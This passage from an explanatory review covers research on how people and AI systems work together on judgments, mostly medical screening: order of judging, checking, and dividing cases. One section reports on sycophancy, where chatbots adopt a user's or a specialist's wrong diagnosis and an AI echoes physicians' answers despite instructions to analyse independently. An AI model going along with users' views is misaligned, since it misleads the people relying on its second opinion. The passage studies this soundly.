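|---|---|---|
| Correct after good advice | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| Correct after misleading advice | 37.3% | 53.5% |
| Copied both parts of misleading advice | 46.8% | 25.8% |

When the AI's advice was misleading, the odds of a correct answer were 1.91 times as high for people who judged before seeing it as for people who saw it first. Those who judged first were about as accurate as the group without AI, while those who saw the advice first were less accurate than that group.

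When the advice was good, the judge-first group's performance differed from the other group's by only one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Judge-first participants also changed a wrong first answer to a correct final one in 19.5% of the cases with good advice. These results suggest that committing to an answer did not make people ignore good advice. But the experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful loss from judging first, and Yan does not claim that the two orders work equally well when the advice is good.

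It is also unclear why judging first helped. The groups differed in more than order, because only the AI-first group was prompted to look at the case again between their first and final answers. Forming an answer first may have helped people notice when the advice conflicted with the evidence, or may just have made them pay more attention to the case.

Judging first did not seem to make people better at sensing when they were wrong. Both groups were on average 77% confident in their correct answers and about 64% confident in their incorrect ones. When the advice was misleading, the judge-first group was overconfident by 17 points and the AI-first group by 32, but the difference is largely because the judge-first group got more answers right.

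### How often the AI has to be wrong

Judging first seems to help when the AI is wrong and may hurt when it is right, so the better order depends on how often the AI is wrong. Half of the advice in Yan's experiment was misleading, which favors judging first, but an AI that is wrong that often would be a poor choice of adviser.

We can illustrate this with the accuracy figures from Yan's experiment by changing the share of wrong advice and assuming that people would respond to good and misleading advice as they did before.

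| Share of advice that is wrong | Accuracy, AI first | Accuracy, judging first | Gain from judging first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.8% | 59.4% | +7.6 points |
| 25% | 59.0% | 62.3% | +3.3 points |
| 10% | 63.3% | 64.0% | +0.7 points |
| 4% | 65.0% | 64.7% | −0.3 points |
| 1% | 65.9% | 65.1% | −0.8 points |

The two orders are equally accurate when

share of wrong advice = loss with good advice / (loss with good advice + gain with wrong advice)

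Here the loss is 1.0 point and the gain is 16.2 points, so the break-even point is 1.0 / 17.2, or about 6%.

This break-even point is very uncertain because the loss with good advice is uncertain. Yan's statistical model, which adjusts for how well participants did before the experiment, gives an odds ratio of 0.82 for judging first with good advice. That is a loss of about 4.5 points, which would move the break-even point to about 22%. At the worst end of the confidence interval, the loss would be about 12 points and the break-even point 43%. At the other end, judging first would help even with good advice, so there would be no break-even point. The experiment therefore supports judging first when the AI is often wrong, but gives little guidance for an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases.

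The same formula helps explain why the other studies found little overall difference. In the experiment with veterinary radiologists, those who judged first lost about 2 points when the AI was right and gained about 4 when it was wrong, so the two orders would break even if the AI were wrong one-third of the time. It was wrong on only about 6% of findings, so the AI-first group should have done slightly better overall, as it did. In Everett and colleagues' experiment, the AI scored at least 12 points higher than physicians without AI, so its influence would usually help. These comparisons are rough because the tasks differ and the measured effects are small relative to their margins of error.

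The illustration leaves out some things that matter in practice. People may follow an AI more readily once they learn that it is usually right, so each of its errors could do more damage when they see its answer first. Having people judge first would then be worthwhile at a lower AI error rate than the formula suggests. The formula also counts all errors equally, although missing a cancer is usually worse than recalling a healthy woman. An AI that is wrong on 5% of cases overall may also be wrong on 30% of some unusual type. If a hospital knows which type, it could ask for a provisional judgment before showing the AI's answer on those cases only.

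### When the AI sees the person's answer

The first answer can also influence an AI that goes second. This could not happen in the veterinary experiment, because the AI received only the X-ray, not the radiologists' answers. A chatbot, however, often receives the user's opinion along with the question.

The physicians who judged first in Everett and colleagues' experiment pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but one of the researchers noticed that it did not always seem to do so. The team therefore took 29 cases from each group, matched by patient, and compared the AI's analyses with physicians' initial answers from the judge-first group.

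In the AI-first group, the AI had never seen these answers, so any overlap shows how often the AI and a physician reach the same ideas independently. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of these cases, compared with 48% when the AI had seen the physician's answers. For the proposed next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. Everett and colleagues did this analysis only after noticing the problem, and the sample is small, but an increase from about 1 case in 29 to 14 in 29 is unlikely to be chance.

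This contamination makes agreement less informative. If their errors are independent, the 85% accurate person and the 90% accurate AI agree on 780 of 1,000 cases and are both wrong on only 15 of these, so an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. Now suppose that the AI sees her answer first and adopts it in half of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed, regardless of who is right. They then agree on 890 cases, but about 83 of the shared answers are wrong, and the chance that an agreed answer is right falls to 91%. The AI's own accuracy falls from 90% to 87.5%, even though the extra agreement makes it seem more reliable to her. (If she instead saw the AI's answer first and adopted it equally often, about 58 of the shared answers would be wrong, because the AI has fewer errors to pass on.)

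Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to go along with the user's views. Everett and colleagues suggest that it comes partly from training that rewards answers people like. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) measured it in five chatbots from different companies, using 200 diagnostic cases about the mouth, jaws and face. Each chatbot received three versions of every case in separate sessions. The first was neutral, the second hinted at a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the third attributed that diagnosis to a specialist.

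Average accuracy fell from 58.8% with the neutral version to 35.5% when the chatbots read that a specialist favored the wrong diagnosis. All five became less accurate. Gemini 3, the most accurate on the neutral cases, dropped from 65.0% to 32.5%, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell the least, to 44.0%. The odds that a chatbot would give the suggested diagnosis were almost three times as high when the suggestion came from a specialist as when it was only a hint. A doctor who enters her own mistaken diagnosis may therefore get it back as an apparent second opinion, and stating her credentials could make this more likely.

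She would have had no warning from the chatbots' stated confidence, which averaged 89.6% on the neutral cases and still averaged 76.7% when the cases included a specialist's wrong diagnosis. In those cases, confidence was also no higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

Geduk and colleagues' results probably overstate how much accuracy a chatbot would lose in practice, because every suggested diagnosis was wrong. A doctor's first answer is often right, and an AI that follows it will be right too. The researchers also left the chatbots' extended reasoning modes off and recorded only one response per prompt, in Turkish. Geduk and colleagues cite other studies that found very different rates of sycophancy, 7.1% in one and 58% in another, using different models, tasks and definitions.

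Contamination also complicates Everett and colleagues' comparison of the two orders. The physicians who judged first received a less independent second opinion than those in the AI-first group, which may be one reason they did slightly worse. Telling the AI to ignore the physician's answers was not enough. It would be safer to give the AI only the case, save its analysis, and add the physician's answers in a later step. The physician and the AI would then each commit to an answer before seeing the other's, as in a redundant arrangement.

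## How carefully do people and AI systems check work that the other has already done?

In a sequential arrangement, whoever goes second can catch the first one's errors. A radiologist who reads a mammogram after an AI has marked it may anchor on the marks, as in the experiments above, and may also search the rest of the image less carefully because the AI has already examined it. When the AI goes second, it can apply the same test to every image, but its warnings help only if the radiologist acts on them.

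### Why checking weakens

A good first reader leaves few errors to find. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, 100 had cancer and the reader recalled 80 of them. Someone who then checks the 9,520 women the reader cleared is looking for 20 cancers, or one in 476 women, compared with one in 100 for the first reader. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes how airports counter this effect by inserting fake threats into the X-ray images that baggage screeners inspect.

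Of the 480 women whom the reader recalled, 400 did not have cancer. Someone checking the recalls therefore encounters an error in five cases out of six, and has less reason to stop looking for errors than when checking the women who were not recalled. The same person could be good at removing false alarms but poor at finding missed cancers.

Divided attention also weakens checking. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. They concluded that it occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention.

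People may also make less effort simply because someone else is doing the same task, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek describes a simulation of a chemical plant where participants did three tasks at once, one of them quality control. Those who could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked much less themselves. They didn't put the saved effort into the task they alone were responsible for, so competition between tasks doesn't fully explain the drop. In another experiment, people checked a document for errors after someone else had been through it. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first person was highly reliable, but not if that person was less reliable.

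Some of this reduced effort is reasonable. A person who correctly believes that the first reader makes few errors should expect less benefit from a long search. But well-calibrated trust can make the remaining errors harder to catch, because the checker searches less carefully when the first reader is more reliable.

People seem to put less effort into a second check when they can see the first person's results. Cymek ran two experiments with a search task modeled on mammography. In each, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. When the second inspectors couldn't see the first inspectors' marks, neither group reduced its effort. When they could see the marks, they searched for less time than the first inspectors did. Despite searching less, they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, the pairs found more targets than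 people working alone.

Nor does adding people always help. Cymek cites two aviation studies where pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people also check less carefully after a machine. The study analyzed data from 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. One group worked alone, while the other saw marks from an industrial robot that had supposedly inspected the boards first. (The robot's inspection was staged, and the researchers had placed the marks in advance.) Each image was blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board they examined and for how long.

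The images contained 96 defects, 24 in each of four blocks. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks but missed five in the last. On average, people working alone found 4.23 of these five, while people working after the robot found 3.30.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how much of the images they uncovered (around 90%) or in how long they took, and they rated their effort similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that participants who followed the robot were "looking but not seeing", meaning that they kept moving the square across the board but paid less attention to what it revealed. If so, a factory's records of inspection time and coverage would not show the drop in attention.

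The evidence for this decline is modest. It is based on five defects, and the reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

It is also unclear whether the cause was social loafing. About a quarter of the images contained at least one defect, so people working alone kept finding them, while people working after the robot went through 240 images with no unmarked defects. The low-prevalence effect could have made them miss more of the last five defects even if they were trying just as hard. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving people who work alone equally few defects to find.

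Even with weaker checking, people and the robot together found 98% of the defects, compared with about 80% for people working alone. The 98% counts the robot's 91 defects and the average of 3.30 that people added, out of 96, and assumes that nobody removed a correct mark. If the people following the robot had found 4.23 of its five misses, an average of 0.8 defects would have escaped instead of 1.7. Less attentive checking roughly doubled the number of defects that got through, although it barely changed the overall detection rate.

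### Radiologists checking an AI or a colleague

Doctors may be more suspicious of an AI than the students were of the robot. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had five radiologists and a commercial AI separately mark suspicious areas on the mammograms of 220 women. Four other radiologists then read every case with the marks from one of these first readers in view. They could keep, dismiss or add marks, and their decision was final.

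For each case, the researchers randomly assigned the second reader either the AI's marks or those of one of the five radiologists. They also randomly decided whether to reveal which it was. All marks appeared as identical boxes, so their style did not give the source away. The results count each breast separately:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
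| AI, then second reader | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist alone (average) | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Radiologist, then second reader | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

Final decisions were less accurate when the AI went first. The odds of a correct decision were 0.75 times those when a radiologist went first (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.97). Sossavi and colleagues call this the total effect of replacing a human first reader with the AI. This effect reflects both the AI's own accuracy and how second readers respond to the AI.

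To isolate how second readers responded, they compared first reads that were equally right or equally wrong. The odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high (1.45 to 3.15) when the AI had gone first. This controlled direct effect came mainly from second readers being more willing to dismiss the AI's false alarms.

Both results can hold at once, as an invented example shows. Suppose a radiologist's first read is right for 840 of 1,000 breasts and the AI's for 740. The second reader keeps 95% of correct first reads from either source. She corrects 30% of a colleague's errors and 50% of the AI's, an odds ratio of about 2.3.

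| Of 1,000 breasts | Radiologist first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| First read right | 840 | 740 |
| Right reads she keeps | 798 | 703 |
| Wrong reads she corrects | 48 of 160 | 130 of 260 |
| Final decision right | 846 | 833 |

She corrects almost three times as many errors after the AI, but there were 100 more errors to begin with. To reach the same final accuracy, she would have to correct 55% of the AI's errors. A hospital choosing a first reader needs the total effect, while the controlled direct effect is more useful for understanding how readers treat the AI.

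On 13 occasions, the second readers' skepticism led them to dismiss a cancer that the AI had correctly marked. They never dismissed one that a radiologist had marked. This helps explain why the second reading raised sensitivity by less than two percentage points after the AI but by about six after a radiologist. These figures are uncertain because the sample included only 95 cancers. The odds ratio of 2.14 averages right and wrong first reads together, so it can obscure that second readers were also more willing to overrule the AI when it was right.

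Some extra skepticism of the AI was warranted, because about 45% of the breasts it flagged had cancer, compared with about 60% of those a radiologist flagged. These percentages are calculated from the figures above and the sample's cancer rate of about 22%. The second readers had seen a summary of the AI's accuracy and typical errors before they started, which may have helped them calibrate their trust on average.

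They also dismissed some kinds of false alarm more often than others. They dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms over benign macrocalcifications (relatively large calcium deposits), 46% of those over the smaller microcalcifications, and only 21% of those over benign masses.

Revealing the first reader's identity raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. These percentages match 60 and 84 out of 440 readings, so they appear to be shares of all readings rather than only those where the first reader was wrong. The abstract attributes the increase to learning that the first reader was an AI, while the results section attributes it to learning who the first reader was, so it is unclear whether second readers would also correct more errors on learning that the marks came from a colleague.

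The sample limits what the experiment can show about routine work. Sossavi and colleagues deliberately included many women with cancer, 85 of 220, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. The AI was also wrong about roughly one breast in four, so the second readers were constantly reminded to check it. After adjustment to a realistic cancer rate, the AI-first arrangement would recall 208 women per 1,000 and the human-first one 168. Both figures are several times the 48 per 1,000 for first readers at the UK centres mentioned earlier. The adjustment reweights the cases, but it can't show how a radiologist reads after hundreds of normal mammograms.

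The AI's poor specificity also depended on its threshold, which the researchers chose to match the radiologists' sensitivity. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but risked missing more cancers. Some of the researchers work for Hera-MI, which makes the AI, and this is a reason to treat the favorable account of readers' behavior with caution, although the main accuracy result isn't favorable to the product.

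These results are compatible with the circuit-board experiment because the robot went 240 images without an error, while the AI erred often enough to keep its checkers alert. A hospital would want an AI that rarely errs, and neither experiment shows how well radiologists would check such an AI over months of screening.

### When the AI checks the radiologist

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study in the German screening program that used AI to check radiologists' work. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and if either found it suspicious, they discussed it with a senior radiologist at a consensus conference. Radiologists could choose, case by case, whether to read in software that included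 the AI.

If a radiologist using this software provisionally judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, a prompt to accept or reject the AI's suggestion then appeared, showing the region in question. The AI's score didn't depend on the radiologist's judgment, and the software applied the same threshold however rare cancer was. An earlier reading therefore could not make the AI's check less thorough, as it might make a person's.

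| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI software | 260,739 |
| AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Prompt appeared after a radiologist cleared it | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the prompt | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the prompts, whereas the veterinary radiologists in the earlier experiment revised their answers in only about 5% of their disagreements with an AI. The German prompts appeared in only about one examination in 117 and required a response. Radiologists also seem to have considered them, since the median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations that the AI rated highly suspicious, compared with 30 seconds for those where it gave no confident verdict.

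Radiologists accepted about half of the prompts, so they weren't automatically accepting or rejecting all of them, but this rate doesn't show whether they accepted the right ones. Of the accepted prompts, 19% led to a cancer diagnosis, but nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected prompts were for women who had cancer.

If none of the rejected prompts marked a cancer, the radiologists accepted every correct prompt and rejected 57% of the incorrect ones, which would be excellent discrimination. If cancer was as common among the rejected prompts as among the accepted ones, the radiologists rejected correct prompts for about 219 cancers and did no better than chance. Eisemann and colleagues plan to investigate the rejected prompts once they have two to three years of follow-up data.

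Accepting a prompt only sent the case to a consensus conference, where radiologists could still decide against a recall. Because a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary discussion, it makes sense to accept many prompts that will turn out to be wrong. The acceptance rate therefore also should not simply match the share of correct prompts. That share is 9% in the first scenario and 19% in the second, so a test that compares the two rates would count accepting 48% as overreliance.

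Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is true only if the other radiologist had also cleared the woman in each case, and the published counts don't show whether this happened. The overall results suggest that the prompts helped radiologists find additional cancers. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and the 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000. However, 61 of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early, non-invasive form that might never have harmed some of the women.

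The comparison with reading without AI was not randomized. Some radiologists read the apparently normal examinations in the AI software and switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted their analysis for this, and several checks supported the adjusted result. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software. The radiologists were also still getting used to the AI, so their acceptance rate may change as they see which prompts lead to a diagnosis.

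PRAIM also provides some evidence of how people check an AI that is usually right. The software tagged examinations as "normal" when it rated them clearly unsuspicious, and radiologists still read them, with a median reading time of only 16 seconds. This doesn't prove that radiologists checked less carefully, because these examinations may have been easier to read and the researchers couldn't measure reading times without the AI.

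Among examinations that the AI tagged as normal, radiologists sent about the same share to a consensus conference in the AI group (5.2%) as in the comparison group (5.1%), which suggests that those in the AI group were no less willing to question them. But radiologists found cancers at a lower rate in the AI group (20 among 154,891 such examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000) than in the comparison group (25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000). With so few cancers and no random assignment, this difference is weak evidence that the tag made radiologists less careful, but it is still a reason to track missed cancers among tagged examinations.

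### Who gains or loses trust after a correction

Corrections can also affect the trust of people who receive the final advice. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* with 157 online participants, who played students planning their courses with a human adviser and could not check the advice themselves.

In half the conditions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser failed to notice at first. Depending on the condition, the adviser then found the problem using a rule book, asked an AI to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from the AI. In the other conditions, the student's choices were valid. Every participant ended up with a correct schedule.

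The adviser's error reduced trust in the adviser on every measure, including perceived expertise and integrity. It also made participants less willing to use the adviser again, which they rated from 1 to 7:

| | No adviser error | Adviser error | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| Adviser asks the AI | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI monitors automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

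Participants who saw the AI correct an error by the adviser trusted the AI about as much as those who saw it with nothing to correct. Whether the adviser consulted the AI or it monitored automatically made no significant difference to trust in the adviser, the AI or the two as a team.

Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people hold the human adviser responsible even when an AI helps produce the result. But they did not ask about responsibility, and ordinary updating could explain much of the asymmetry. In the running-count example, even with successes and failures weighted equally, one success would raise trust only from 75% to 80%, while one failure would lower it to 60%. Participants may likewise have expected the software to know the course rules already. The AI was also never wrong and gave no reasons or confidence level, so participants had little basis for revising their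 opinion of it.

The experiment involved a single interaction with modest stakes, so its results may not carry over to patients or to people who work with the same adviser for years. If they do, experts might prefer to hide an AI's corrections from their clients. But the table shows no evidence that advisers lose more trust when an AI corrects them than when they find the mistake unaided. The drop in trust was smallest with automatic monitoring, although the differences between the three drops were not statistically significant and the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

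## When should cases be divided between the person and the AI?

When a person and an AI system both judge every case, the person spends much of her time on cases the AI would have got right without her, and she sometimes replaces its right answer with a wrong one. A parallel split avoids both problems by assigning each case to either the person or the AI, but then nobody checks for mistakes. Whether the split is better depends on how much a second judge would help.

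### How people and AI do together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

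The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

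| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A person with the final say improves on the AI's accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. If the 85% accurate person and the 90% accurate AI make independent errors, only she is right on 85 of 1,000 cases, and only the AI is right on 135. If she keeps her own answer in 40% of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, she corrects 34 of the AI's errors and introduces 54 new ones. Together they get 880 cases right, 20 fewer than the AI alone.

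*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives general conditions of this kind and applies them to seven clinical case studies. It describes a "dominance trap", in which people become less likely to correct an AI because it is much more accurate than they are. The person and the AI together may then do no better than the AI alone, even though people could have caught some of its errors.

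Comparing combinations with the better of the person alone and the AI alone is slightly unfair to the combinations. Researchers use the same noisy results to identify the better one and to score it, so its score will tend to be a little too high. The meta-analysis also provides little evidence about dividing the work, because only three of the experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. On average, the combinations in those three scored 0.22 standard deviations above the better of the two, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

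The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone.

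This time, experiments with some division of labor had better results on both comparisons. This pattern is suggestive but not established. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the labor may differ from the rest in other ways. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

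### Radiologists who gained nothing from an AI's predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, show in more detail what goes wrong. They had 227 radiologists examine chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw the AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The standard for a correct answer was the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test.

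The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though they moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the AI's estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the panel's judgment.

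Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own. They also treated the two estimates as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a condition is present in half of all cases, and a radiologist sees a shadow that makes her 60% sure of it. If the AI also reports 60%, treating its estimate as independent would raise hers to 69%. But if the AI is reacting only to the same shadow, she should stay at 60%.

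Something like this seems to have happened when the AI was uncertain. When its predicted probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, while a statistical model that combined the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring named two possible remedies: training people to combine the evidence better, and training AI systems to focus on information that people aren't already using, even if this makes the AI less accurate by itself. Without either, it may be better for the AI or a radiologist to judge each case alone.

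### How an AI decides which cases to pass on

In deferral, the AI passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. The AI first gives the case a score, such as a 30% probability of disease. A rule then compares the expected loss if the AI decides with the expected loss if a person is asked, including the person's time, and chooses the option with the lower loss.

The scores have to be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the cases with a score of 30% really do have the disease. The rule also needs to know how often the person errs. In the following example, a missed disease costs $1,000, a false alarm $500 and a person's reading $10. The person misses 15% of diseased cases and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy ones, whatever the AI's score. (The ratio of two to one between the costs of a miss and a false alarm is close to what Agarwal and colleagues inferred from radiologists' decisions,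 and $10 is about what they paid per patient. The other numbers are invented.)

| AI's score | AI's own decision | Cost if the AI decides | Cost if the person decides | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Clear | $20 | $62 | AI |
| 30% | Clear | $300 | $90 | Person |
| 95% | Flag | $25 | $155 | AI |

Clearing the case with a score of 30% has an expected cost of $300 (0.30 × $1,000), and flagging it has an expected cost of $350 (0.70 × $500), so the AI would clear it. If the person decides instead, the expected cost is $45 for misses (0.30 × 0.15 × $1,000), $35 for false alarms (0.70 × 0.10 × $500) and $10 for her time.

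With these numbers, the AI should keep cases that score below about 7% or above about 73% and pass the rest to a person. If errors cost much less, with a miss below $40 and a false alarm below $20, the AI should keep every case because a $10 reading would never be worth buying.

Agarwal and colleagues made a similar calculation from their radiologists' error rates for airspace opacity, but allowed a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. If a missed case cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything. As the cost rose, the share of cases that needed a radiologist grew to 51%, and in most of these the radiologist should work without the AI's estimate. The split with the fewest costly errors did better than having a radiologist read every case, and it saved $4.90 per patient in reading time. These are calculations from data already collected, so they don't show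 how radiologists would behave if the AI took half of their cases.

An AI's confidence isn't enough to determine who should decide a case. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules that combine the probability estimates of several agents, human or AI, into one decision. Without further assumptions about how the estimates are related, the only rules guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate agent are those that in effect always follow the same agent. One possible solution is to let an agent step in only on "obvious" cases, but a probability close to 0 or 1 isn't enough to make a case obvious in the required sense. Even when an AI is 95% sure, the person should decide if they would be right on 99% of those cases. A deferral rule therefore needs data on how accurate people are at each level of the AI's score. Even with such data, the best rule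 may be hard to find, since Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is computationally infeasible in general.

### Five ways to share fact-checking

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested dividing cases between people and AI. Online participants judged whether statements were true or false, with help from GPT-4o. In the first stage, everyone saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers measured how often people were right at each probability.

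The researchers could then compare people with the AI case by case. When a calibrated AI is 95% sure that a statement is true, it will be right 95% of the time. People who saw a confident AI assessment were right less often than the AI would have been alone, so the AI should have decided those cases itself. When the AI was unsure, people did better than it would have.

In the second stage, each participant judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's plan for this stage, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants.

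| Policy | Who decides when the AI is confident | What people see on their own cases |
|---|---|---|
| Automation with disclosure | AI | The AI's probability |
| Automation without disclosure | AI | No AI assessment |
| Disclosure only | Person | The AI's probability |
| Stoplight | Person | One of three broad levels |
| No AI | Person | No AI assessment |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was sure of and showing people its assessment of the rest did best, but automating the same cases without showing people the assessment did about as well. When people had to make every decision, seeing the AI's assessment helped, and showing it as one of three broad levels was about as useful as giving the exact probability. The accuracy of all five policies was within 1.6 percentage points of what the researchers had predicted from the first stage.

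Agarwal and colleagues found that participants gave the AI's assessments about the right weight but made too little use of confident ones because they were overconfident in their own knowledge. Telling them to trust the AI more would have addressed the wrong problem. In the radiology experiment, people did give the AI too little weight, so a remedy that works in one workplace may not suit another.

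The researchers also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would pass a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements to people, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They did not run the experiment again, so the estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as participants in 2024 did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

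Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. Suppose an AI clears 5,000 of 10,000 mammograms, and five of the 100 cancers are among them. The share of cancers among the radiologists' cases almost doubles, from 1% to 1.9%. This could weaken the low-prevalence effect, but it may also make radiologists quicker to recall healthy women. Error rates from before the split may therefore no longer apply. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking model accounts for some of this response, but the calculation for radiologists does not.

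### When people choose what to hand over

People can also decide for themselves which work to give an AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. In one type of question, any team member, human or AI, could buzz in with an answer. If that answer was wrong, the whole team was shut out of the question and could lose points. Teams could mute an AI before a question, without knowing what it would answer, but it then stayed muted for the rest of the game.

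The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AI teammates at times than they would have by leaving them on. These teams got 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. They muted AIs that had recently done badly, and were more likely to mute AIs on topics where the AIs were weaker, such as music and spatial reasoning.

Their timing was worse. Only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. Some of the late decisions may have been reasonable, because a team that can't reverse its choice has good reason to wait for more evidence. The timing figures also need some caution because they seem inconsistent. Gor and colleagues report that muting came 3.4 questions too early on average, but if only 18% of decisions were early, by an average of 9.8 questions, the overall average could be at most 1.8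 questions too early.

On another type of question, the team agreed on an answer first and then saw the answers of two AIs, and its accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to follow would have reached 77.6%. These results can't be compared directly with those for muting, because the questions and scoring were different. But they illustrate how people who delegate without seeing the AI's answer lose the chance to use anything in it and have to rely on the AI's general record.

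An AI that chooses which cases to pass to a person has a confidence score for each case, which should give it an advantage over a person who chooses knowing only the topic. That advantage depends on good calibration, and the AIs in the tournaments were poorly calibrated. One was 90% confident that the answer to a question was Willy Wonka, when the correct answer was Christ. When teams chose an answer based on the AIs' stated confidence, they were right only 52.3% of the time. If these AIs had used their raw confidence to decide when to defer, they would have kept many questions they should have passed to a person.

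Letting the AI choose who handles each case therefore makes sense if someone has checked its scores against many known outcomes and corrected them where necessary. If nobody has, people who have watched it work on several topics may choose better.

### What a split hides from the person

Suppose an AI keeps 80% of cases, on which it is 95% accurate, and passes the other 20%, on which it would be 60% accurate, to a person. The person also finds the passed cases harder and would be right on 75% of them, compared with 87.5% of the cases the AI keeps.

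| | Cases | AI would be right on | Person would be right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps | 800 | 760 (95%) | 700 (87.5%) |
| AI passes on | 200 | 120 (60%) | 150 (75%) |
| All | 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 850 (85%) |

Dividing the work gives 760 + 150 = 910 right answers, more than either would get alone. But if the AI shows her a suggestion with each case it passes on, and she later learns the right answers, she will see an AI that is right 60% of the time. If she never learns them and has to judge the AI by how often it agrees with her, it will look even worse, because they agree on only 55% of these cases if their errors are independent.

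Her low opinion of the AI is correct for the cases she sees but wrong for the ones she doesn't. If she persuades her manager that an AI with 60% accuracy shouldn't decide anything, and takes back all the work, the number of right answers falls from 910 to 850.

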